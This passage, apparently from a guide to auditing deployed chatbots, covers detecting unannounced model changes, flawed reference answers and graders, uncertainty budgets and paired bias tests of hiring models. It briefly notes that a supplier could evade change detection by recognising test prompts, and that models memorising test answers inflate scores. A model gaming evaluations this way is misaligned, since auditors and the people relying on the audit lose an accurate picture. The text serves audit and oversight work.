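Some of the best evidence about unannounced changes comes from a supplier. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse that August and September. The company says all three faults were in its infrastructure and that it never reduces quality because of demand.

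The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing between servers misrouted more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips, and sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. This fault surfaced when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding it.

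Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the problems users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, the faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

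The benefits panel would probably also have missed the early stage. If 0.8% of its questions had gone to the wrong servers and all those answers had been wrong, the score would have dropped by less than 0.7 points, which is within ordinary run-to-run variation. If 16% had been misrouted and the score on those questions had fallen by 25 points, the overall score would have dropped by four points. That would have set off the alarm, but only if the auditors had run the panel at about that time. The average would also have hidden how unevenly the errors were spread across users, because a user who reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back to it for follow-up questions.

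A case from spring 2026 shows why auditors need to test the product that people use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make the tool faster, and told users in a message inside the product. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

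None of the three affected the developer interface, so an auditor who tested the models there would have found nothing wrong. A frozen panel detects changes only in the situations it covers. A panel of single questions would have missed the March bug even inside the product, because the bug appeared only in long sessions with a break. The company's code reviews and automated tests missed it too.

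### Detecting a change through the interface

Running a whole panel every hour would be expensive, but cheaper methods can now check only whether a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token. Some suppliers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers averaged them over 24 hourly requests and compared each average with the one from the next 24.

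The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for up to about four months, where an endpoint is one model as served by one supplier. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected models whose files are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of what had changed, so they counted only very large jumps, at least 12 standard deviations above the usual level. When they asked some of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't answer.

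At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, checking an endpoint every hour in this way would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only the text of a model's replies. The researchers search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes answers with one and sometimes the other, even at temperature 0. Near-ties make an AI judge's rankings unstable, but they help detect changes because even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. The researchers found such prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints.

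In a separate trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight. For one of the eight, the supplier Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. An auditor who relied on the name in the request would have been testing the wrong model.

Both methods can be too sensitive for an audit. In laboratory tests, they often detected a single step of further training, a change no claimant would notice. They also don't show whether the model or the infrastructure changed, or whether the answers got better or worse. They are most useful as a trigger for the full panel, which the agency could run whenever an hourly check detects a change, as well as once a week in case the checks miss something. A supplier could hide changes by recognising the test prompts and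 answering them consistently, although Chauvin and colleagues think getting caught would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

### When the change is an improvement

The agency's manager may object to treating every change as a problem. Suppliers mostly update models to improve them, and an agency that froze an old version would miss those improvements and the security fixes. If the panel score rises to 86%, above the upper control limit, raising an alarm seems odd.

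The manager is right that the agency shouldn't refuse updates. But the alarm only means that the chatbot is no longer the one the auditors tested, and a better average can hide new mistakes. On the old version, 300 questions were always right, 40 were always wrong and 60 were right half the time. Suppose the update corrects 26 of the 40 but breaks 12 of the 300, and leaves the other 60 as they were. The average is now

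(300 − 12 + 26 + 30) / 400 = 86%

If all 12 broken questions are about disability benefits, the agency's disability claimants now get wrong advice, and the higher score doesn't show this. The old audit is no longer evidence that these people are treated correctly. Regulators have the same problem if they check a system once and assume, as Chauvin and colleagues put it, that the supplier will keep serving the same model.

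A changed system therefore needs a new audit, but the auditors don't have to start over. They can run the panel several times and list the questions that the system used to answer correctly and reliably but no longer does. If those questions point to a particular group of claimants, the auditors can test that group more thoroughly. This would be manageable at the average rate of 0.86 detected changes per endpoint per year, though one supplier's endpoints changed more than twice a year.

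After accepting an update, the auditors need a new baseline for the control chart, but they should also keep the original. Five updates could each lower the chatbot's score by one point and stay within the limits set after the previous update, but together they would lower it from 82.5% to 77.5%.

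## Error: reference answers and stated uncertainty

A control chart can show that the benefits chatbot still gets the same score as in January. But if some of the reference answers were wrong then, the score has been wrong all along. To find out how far a score may be from the truth, the auditors have to check the reference answers and the grader, then work out how much uncertainty remains.

### Where reference answers come from

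Human annotators write some reference answers and AI systems produce others, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. A conventional program can also calculate them from written rules, such as those for tax or benefits, but the program can contain errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax benchmark built this way. Its instructions set a floor of zero for one line of the calculation, but the program that calculated the final answers omitted it. Restoring the floor changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, so the benchmark could penalise a model for following the instructions.

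Checking every reference answer by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors look for shortcuts. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. An AI model with access to authoritative sources then checked 998 of these questions and found the reference answer wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653. Agreement among models is therefore useful for finding suspicious questions but is a poor reason to change the reference answer. This method also misses questions on which the models and the reference answer share a mistake.

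Benchmarks in physics had more serious problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent failures on three benchmarks drawn from public sources. They attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. After they removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points. An audit of failures tends to raise scores because it leaves out wrong answers that the grader accepted. Even so, a correction this large means that the original scores were a poor measure of the models' ability in physics.

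Expert review in advance reduces such mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a later audit of 138 of those problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if all the others were sound.

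### When the experts disagree

Suppose two caseworkers independently decide whether the person in each of the 400 panel questions qualifies for a benefit. They agree on 360, or 90%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each of them says "qualifies" 70% of the time, two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the questions. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures in NIST's catalogue of AI metrics, corrects for this:

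κ = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.76

The auditors then need a rule for the other 40 questions, such as sending them to a senior adviser. They should keep both original answers and the adviser's decision. If the chatbot gave a caseworker's answer that the adviser rejected on 12 of the 70 questions it got wrong, its error rate is 17.5% by the official answers and 14.5% if either caseworker's answer is acceptable. Publishing both figures would show the agency how much of the error rate depends on contested readings of the rules. Both caseworkers can make the same mistake, so a high kappa doesn't guarantee that the answers they agree on are correct.

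### No kilogram for chatbots

The cook's 500 g reference weight has a calibration history that someone can follow. A company that sells weights sends its reference standard to a national institute such as NIST, which measures it and returns it with a statement of the result and its uncertainty. The company uses that standard to calibrate a working standard, then uses the working standard to calibrate the weights it sells. Metrologists call this property traceability. JCGM's definition of *metrological traceability* requires "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". The internationally agreed definition of the kilogram is at the top of the cook's chain.

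No quantity that describes a chatbot's performance has such a chain yet. The agency could document how each reference answer follows from the benefit rules, official guidance and a caseworker's reading of both. That would make the answers easier to check, but none of those steps is a calibration with a known uncertainty. There is also no agreed standard for how hard the questions should be. If two agencies' chatbots both score 82.5% on their own panels, the scores don't show that they are equally accurate, whereas two traceable 500 g weights are equal to within their stated uncertainties.

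Certified reference data might take the place of the standard weight. Duncan suggests in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* that institutes such as Britain's NPL could build quality-assured benchmark datasets from calibrated measurements. Louise Wright of NPL similarly said at a forum that test and training data should be traceable, according to *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026* (2026), a post by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Germany's metrology institute has developed a framework for assessing the quality of medical datasets and presented it at a symposium (BIPM, 2025).

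This should work best where the correct answer is a physical measurement. If software estimates the size of a tumour from a scan, a laboratory can scan an artificial object whose size it has measured with a calibrated instrument. No instrument measures entitlement to housing support, so for the benefits chatbot a certificate could at most record who checked each answer and how.

Another candidate is a test set that a neutral body keeps secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which organisations submit private datasets and developers submit models. NIST (2026) plans to run the models in a closed environment and publish their scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, all three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Every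 model is tested on the same questions, which is an advantage over separate panels. But the reference answers can still be wrong, and secrecy leaves fewer people to notice mistakes.

Secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested on SWE-bench Verified could reproduce the original human-written solution to a problem. A contaminated test is like a kitchen scale set to show exactly 500 g whenever a particular reference weight is on it. The reading looks perfect but doesn't show whether the scale can weigh flour accurately.

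If the benefits chatbot had memorised the answers to a fifth of the panel and got 82.5% of the rest right, it would score

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 82.5% = 86%

NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. An agency that rents its model sends all 400 questions to the supplier every time it runs the panel, so it needs a contract that forbids training on them. The auditors could also hold back 100 questions and compare the model's scores on these with its scores on the questions already used. But the difference would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the comparison would probably miss an inflation of 3.5 points.

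### More questions or more runs

If the 400 questions stand for all the questions that claimants might ask, repeated runs reduce only the repetition part of the variance (0.0375), not the part from differences between questions (0.1069). The standard error of the score is

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, one run | √((0.1069 + 0.0375) / 400) | 1.9 points |
| 400 questions, five runs | √((0.1069 + 0.0375/5) / 400) | 1.7 points |
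| 2,000 questions, one run | √((0.1069 + 0.0375) / 2,000) | 0.85 points |

The last two designs both need 2,000 answers from the chatbot. Asking new questions halves the standard error, while repeating the same questions barely reduces it. New questions take more work, however, because a caseworker has to work out each reference answer. Repeats need no new reference answers, and a few are worth including to find unstable answers.

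Which standard error to report depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises guidance published in February 2026 that separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose the agency has promised that its chatbot is right at least 80% of the time. For these 400 questions, one run gives 82.5% ± 1.9 points at 95% confidence, which is above the target. For claimants' questions in general, the range is ± 3.8 points, which extends down to 78.7%, so the run doesn't establish that the chatbot meets the promise for the public. *HiBayES* (2025) similarly warns that a score of 82% reported without its uncertainty doesn't establish that a model has passed an 80% safety threshold.

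NIST analyzed the results of 22 language models with a generalized linear mixed model instead of simple averages. This method estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together. It usually gave narrower ranges for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check. It also shows where extra runs would help. The models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the logic test, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeating the same questions would therefore help more on the logic test, while adding new questions would help more on the table test.

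All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the auditors wrote the panel by inventing 100 families and asking four questions about each. If the chatbot misunderstands a family's circumstances, it may get all four wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between questions about the same family, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5

and the standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.0 points. The 400 questions carry as much information as 160 unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found real benchmarks on which allowing for such clusters more than tripled the standard error. When the auditors enlarge the panel, they should therefore add new families, not more questions about the old ones.

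### Correcting for an imperfect grader

So far the grader has made no mistakes. Suppose it is now an AI model that catches 90% of the wrong answers and passes 95% of the right ones. The chatbot gets 70 of the 400 questions wrong. The grader catches 63 of those but also marks 16 or 17 of the 330 right answers as wrong, so the observed error rate is 19.9% instead of the true 17.5%.

The auditors see only the 19.9% and have to work backwards. Let e be the true error rate, c the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f the share of right answers that it wrongly marks as wrong. Then

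observed rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (observed rate − f) / (c − f) = (0.199 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 17.5%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in this form for AI failure rates. The direction of the error depends on the chatbot as well as the grader. This grader overstates error rates below one in three and understates higher ones, so a bad chatbot and a good one would look more alike than they are. If half the answers were wrong, it would report 47.5%.

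The auditors don't know c and f exactly. They have to estimate them from answers that people have marked too. Suppose caseworkers mark a separate random sample of 200 answers and find 40 wrong and 160 right. The grader catches 36 of the 40 and passes 152 of the 160. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that includes the doubt about these figures. Writing o for the observed rate, it becomes

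u² = [o(1 − o)/400 + e² × c(1 − c)/40 + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/160] / (c − f)²

which gives a standard error of 3.0 points. With a perfect grader it would be 1.9, and with an imperfect one whose error rates the auditors knew exactly, 2.3. Most of the extra doubt comes from f, because most of the chatbot's answers are right and a small change in f affects all of them.

The auditors would get a more precise estimate without the AI grader. Using only the caseworkers' 200 marks, the standard error would be √(0.1444/200), or 2.7 points, compared with 3.0 with the grader. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They estimated the error rates of seven AI judges by treating the human votes as correct. Even with unlimited AI judgments, none of the seven would have given a more precise result than spending the same human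 effort on direct marking. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest. On an easier benchmark, the older GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to improve on direct marking.

The grader is more useful if the auditors can reuse the caseworkers' 200 marks every week, but that requires c and f to stay the same. They might change if an update makes the chatbot write longer, more cautious answers that the grader marks less accurately. The correction also works badly with a weak grader. If c were 60% and f were 40%, the auditors would divide by 0.2 instead of 0.85, which would multiply any uncertainty in the observed rate by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in this situation.

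Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids the division. In its simplest form, it subtracts the grader's average mistake from the grader's result for the panel. On the 200 answers, the grader marked 44 as wrong (22%) and the caseworkers 40 (20%), so the estimate for the panel is 19.9 − 2 = 17.9%. A refined version adjusts the size of the correction to reduce the variance. But Lee and colleagues show that this kind of method gives wrong estimates if the share of errors in the answers people marked differs from the share in the panel. If the auditors had chosen 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the grader would have marked 47.5% as wrong, and the simple correction would have raised the estimate to 22.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still have given 17.5%. The simple correction therefore suits a random sample of current answers, and the formula suits a fixed collection that the auditors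 reuse.

### How reliable graders have been

The figures of 90% and 95% are close to those measured in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known correct labels, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). The researchers then used it on 65,704 pairs and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. They recalculated the result 10,000 times, randomly redrawing the papers and the grader's error rates each time, so that the reported range covered the uncertainty in both. They acknowledge that the method assumes the same error rates across all the pairs.

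Graders that follow fixed rules are more repeatable, but they can be much too strict. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* found that grader errors dominated on the two benchmarks with rule-based graders. On a third, which also used an AI judge, the experts examined 22 cases and attributed three to the grader and 18 to the benchmark. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined questions about images, for which software compares a model's short answer with the reference. On one benchmark, an AI judge accepted between 28% and 48% of the answers that the software had marked wrong, depending on the model. Counting these as correct would raise the scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On a benchmark about charts, the judge accepted at most 4%. The judge saw only the text and reviewed only answers marked wrong, so these results are better evidence of how much the choice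 of grader matters than of the correct score.

The reliability of AI graders depends so heavily on the task that no single figure for it would help the benefits agency. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check any AI grader against human judgments on a representative sample of their own material. For the agency, this means having caseworkers mark a sample of answers about benefits, including long and evasive ones, without seeing the AI's verdicts.

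### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list every source of uncertainty in a table called an uncertainty budget, express each as a standard uncertainty, and combine them as the cook did for the flour. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the metrologists' guide to uncertainty suits medical AI systems, where uncertainty passes through several stages.

Most of the entries for the benefits chatbot are already available. The wording entry comes from the four versions of the panel. Suppose a review suggests that up to eight of the 400 reference answers could be wrong, which could move the error rate by up to two points either way. If every shift in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty for that entry is 2/√3, or about 1.2 points.

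| Source of doubt | One wording, one run | Four wordings, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wording | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Grader | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Reference answers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Combined (percentage points)** | **5.6** | **3.7** |

With one wording, the measured error rate could easily be 11 points above or below the rate claimants actually experience. The usual 1.9-point standard error covers only the sources of error in the first two rows. The table also shows that extra money is better spent on wordings than on questions. Doubling the number of questions would lower the combined standard error only from 5.6 to 5.4 points, while adding three wordings would lower it to 3.7.

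The budget is approximate. The wording entry is based on only four versions, so a careful auditor would multiply the total by somewhat more than two to get a 95% range. The calculation also treats the sources as independent. If the same caseworkers wrote the reference answers and marked the sample for the grader, a misreading of the rules would affect both entries, and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated.

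### Errors too rare to average

Some wrong answers are much worse than others. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours costs someone a bus fare, while one that tells a disabled person to withdraw a valid claim can cost them their income. Each counts as one error in 400. The auditors should count severe errors separately, but if these are rare, the panel is too small to measure how often they occur.

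Suppose the chatbot makes no severe errors on the panel. If its true rate of severe errors were p, the chance of seeing none in 400 independent questions would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.75%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of questions. If 10,000 people a month use the chatbot, finding no severe errors in 400 questions is compatible with up to 75 severe errors a month. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditors would need about 30,000 questions without a severe error. Asking the same 400 questions 75 times would not be enough, because it would never test the situations the panel leaves out.

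If the grader misses one severe error in ten, the limit rises from 0.75% to 0.83%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, a caseworker has to read about 20 flagged answers out of the 400 before anyone can say that there were no severe errors.

Adding a row to the budget wouldn't solve the problem, because the budget describes uncertainty about an average, which doesn't show how serious each mistake is. The auditors can report the number of severe errors, with its upper limit, next to the error rate. They can also search for severe errors by writing questions about situations where bad advice would do the most damage. These questions are more likely to reveal a dangerous answer than 400 ordinary ones, but they can't be used to estimate how often claimants receive one, because they aren't a sample of what people ask.

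## Bias: leaning instruments and unequal treatment

The chatbot's error rate across all claimants doesn't show whether it makes most of its mistakes with one group. In everyday speech, that would be called bias, but metrologists use the word for systematic error. The term "group disparity" avoids the confusion. It means a difference in how a system treats groups of people or how often it is wrong about them.

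Measurement bias and unequal treatment can each occur without the other. A scale that adds 4 g to every reading affects all cooks equally, and an accurate test can reveal a large disparity in how a chatbot treats different groups. But an instrument whose error differs between groups can show a disparity that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

### Graders that lean

Suppose the benefits chatbot answers in the style of the question, so people who write informally get informal answers. It is wrong 17.5% of the time in both styles. The AI grader catches 90% of the wrong answers in either style, but it also fails 5% of the correct formal answers and 15% of the correct informal ones. The auditors would then see these error rates:

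formal: 0.90 × 17.5% + 0.05 × 82.5% = 19.9%

informal: 0.90 × 17.5% + 0.15 × 82.5% = 28.1%

The eight-point gap comes entirely from the grader. A different grader could hide a real gap. If 25% of the informal answers were wrong, but the grader caught only 64.5% of them and failed 5% of the correct ones, the observed failure rate would be 19.9%, the same as for formal answers.

Some language models mark answers down for their style when grading. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer in three styles while trying to keep the content the same. Two open models graded the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore style. Informal essays lost 1.90 points with one model and 1.20 with the other, and essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 and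 0.90. In mathematics and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero. The exact sizes of the penalties are uncertain, because each condition had only 20 answers and it is hard to make an essay informal without slightly weakening its argument.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, the AI graders that developers use to train chatbots. When software translated the texts into African American Language, the graders' accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell by an average of 4 percentage points. All 17 also scored the translations lower than the originals. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine graders favored the African American Language version and six favored the other. Stilted translation may therefore explain part of the penalty, so a test for bias can have a systematic error of its own.

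Auditors can address this by estimating the grader's mistakes separately for each group. Caseworkers would mark a sample of formal answers and a sample of informal ones, and the auditors would correct each group's error rate using the grader's mistakes in that group's sample. High overall agreement between the grader and people is not enough. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated statistical tests on raw AI scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small lean looks statistically significant when the grader has little random error.

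### The same application under two names

Once the auditors trust the grader, they can look for disparities in the system itself. The classic method is the paired test. Civil rights groups in the United States sent pairs of people of different races, who were otherwise as alike as possible, to ask about the same flat. Economists later did the same with job applications. In a well-known 2004 experiment, employers in Boston and Chicago received fictitious résumés with distinctively White or Black names. Résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. A 2022 study sent about 83,000 applications to large US employers, and distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) in *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

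AI systems are easier to test than employers. An employer might notice two identical résumés, so researchers in the field had to vary more than the name. A model that handles each request separately can get exactly the same application twice. An auditor can proceed like this:

1. Collect realistic applications, including many borderline ones, since a name is unlikely to change the decision on a hopeless applicant.
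2. Make two copies of each and change one attribute, such as the name. Use many names per group, so that the result doesn't depend on a few of them.
3. Send the copies in separate sessions and in random order. If the system compares candidates side by side, put each group in each position equally often.
4. Include identical pairs. Any difference in the decisions on these is noise.
5. Plant a known disparity in part of the data and check that the analysis finds it.

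*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows why measuring bias requires care. When five models ranked four candidates, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender in the rankings, although the difference between the two effects was within the noise. In a side experiment, a new wording of the instructions seemed to lower Black candidates' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then found that their software had attached Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

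### A thousand pairs

Suppose a company uses an AI system to shortlist job applicants, and auditors send it 1,000 matched pairs of applications. The system selects 300 with names from group A and 280 with names from group B.

| | B selected | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A selected** | 260 | 40 |
| **A rejected** | 20 | 680 |

The selection-rate ratio is 28% / 30% = 0.93. This passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. New York City's bias audit law also relies on such ratios.

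McNemar's test uses only the 60 pairs in which the two decisions differ. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

χ² = (|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) ≈ 6.0

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 70 audits, so the system probably does favour group A. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 3.5. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 300 out of 1,000 with 280 out of 1,000 would get a p-value of 0.32 and miss it.

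The two results don't contradict each other, because the ratio describes the size of the gap and the p-value describes how easily chance could produce it. A small sample can produce an alarming ratio by chance. If the system selects three applicants from group A and two from group B out of ten pairs, the ratio is 0.67 because of a single application. A p-value can be low even when the gap is tiny, if the sample is large enough. With 100,000 pairs and the same share of differing decisions, a gap of only 0.2 points would also give a p-value of 0.01.

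The ratio also depends on how selective the system is. In the 2004 experiment, callback rates of about 6.5% and 9.7% give a ratio of 0.67. The same gap of 3.2 points between rates of 90% and 93.2% would give 0.97. An auditor should therefore report both rates along with the ratio.

Neither figure shows which applicants lost out because of their names. Suppose the auditors also send 1,000 pairs of identical applications, and 50 of the pairs get two different decisions. Then most of the 60 differing decisions in the real test are probably noise, and only the excess of 20 in favour of A is evidence of an effect. The auditors would have to send each version of an application many times to find out whether the name matters for that application.

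A paired test also doesn't measure how the system treats the company's real applicants, who don't come in matched pairs. A system that ignores names may still select far fewer people from group B, for example because it marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common in that group. The four-fifths rule was meant for real selections like these, and on them the ratio could be well below 0.8 even if the paired test showed no difference.

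### Hiring audits that disagree

Recent paired tests of language models have found effects that differ in size and even in direction. The table includes *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which tests whether models that seem fair in simple tests stay fair when the request resembles a real one.

| Audit | What the models did | Sample | Result |
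|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Decided whether to interview | Real résumés and invented scenarios, with company details in some tests | Near zero in simple tests, up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates in realistic ones |
| Gao and colleagues | Decided whether to call back | 24,024 Black–White pairs for each of 14 models | One model favours White names by 2.1 points, the others range from no clear gap to 3.0 points for Black names |
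| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rated, shortlisted and ranked | 12 profiles under 40 pairs of first and last names, five models | No gap that survives correction for the number of tests |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated a salary | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each, five models | Male versions 0.98% to 2.82% higher |

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names. Among the pairs with differing decisions, 953 favoured the White name and 443 the Black name. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, though two of those nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women.

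The trend is plausible, but a single model represents the older generation, and it approved 91% of all applicants, so it is a poor stand-in for a selective employer. The researchers also assumed that temperature 0 makes decisions repeatable, which is often untrue, and they don't report a control with identical pairs. GPT-oss-120b's decisions, for example, differed within 2,803 pairs (11.7%), split almost evenly between the two groups. Without a control, nobody can tell whether the model is noisy or the names help some Black applicants and harm others.

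Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Profiles with Black names got slightly higher hiring ratings, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for 36 planned comparisons. Additional data limited any penalty for Black names in the hiring rankings to 0.052 places, which makes the result more informative than a simple failure to find an effect. The study's weakness is that it used only 12 profiles, so few applicants may have been borderline, and the names hardly changed the shortlisting decisions.

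### Do wording and realism explain the conflict?

Much of the difference in the size of the gaps comes from how realistic the tests are. Karvonen and Marks gave every model an instruction not to discriminate, which worked in simple tests. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points between Black and White candidates. Asking for reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but it came back when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity statements in Meta's text caused the gap, but it persisted when they deleted those statements.

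Every gap in that study favoured Black and female candidates, so realism does not explain the direction of the bias. The choice of output explains more. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé but recommended paying her less. An audit of hiring decisions and an audit of salaries could therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions about the same model.

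The wording of the application also matters. In the main test by Keita and colleagues, the male and female versions had different names and pronouns, but the male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". The researchers separated the two effects in a smaller test with 300 résumés. When the four models tested were given the role of an ordinary recruiter, male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all four, by 1.0% to 2.5%, and a male name, title and pronouns raised it in three, by 1.2% to 1.5%.

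The exception was GPT-4o-mini, for which the estimate was 0.4% lower under a male name, a difference that could be due to chance. The same model favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback test by Gao and colleagues. The male advantage in salaries came from the descriptions, so the two audits only seemed to disagree about this model.

Rewording the instructions had less effect. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of the rating instruction and found no change in how the models treated Black and White names. But they tested only two paraphrases in one domain, and the company details that Karvonen and Marks added are also part of the prompt, so this result doesn't show that prompt changes in general have little effect.

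Comparing candidates side by side can also increase bias, depending on how the text signals identity. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap was larger when they saw both versions together. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect when names signaled identity.

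Averages over large groups can hide opposing effects within them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 audit with more than 360,000 résumés that found lower scores for Black men and higher scores for Black women. Results from the United States may not carry over to other countries. For India, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing names associated with gender, caste or region had no significant effect.

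An employer therefore cannot learn from published audits how its own system behaves. That requires a test using the employer's model, prompt and kind of decision, with résumés like the ones it receives.

### COMPAS and the scores that cannot be equal

Paired tests check whether changing a name changes a decision. Other definitions of fairness are based on how often a system is right about real people in each group. A dispute about American courts showed that these definitions can conflict.

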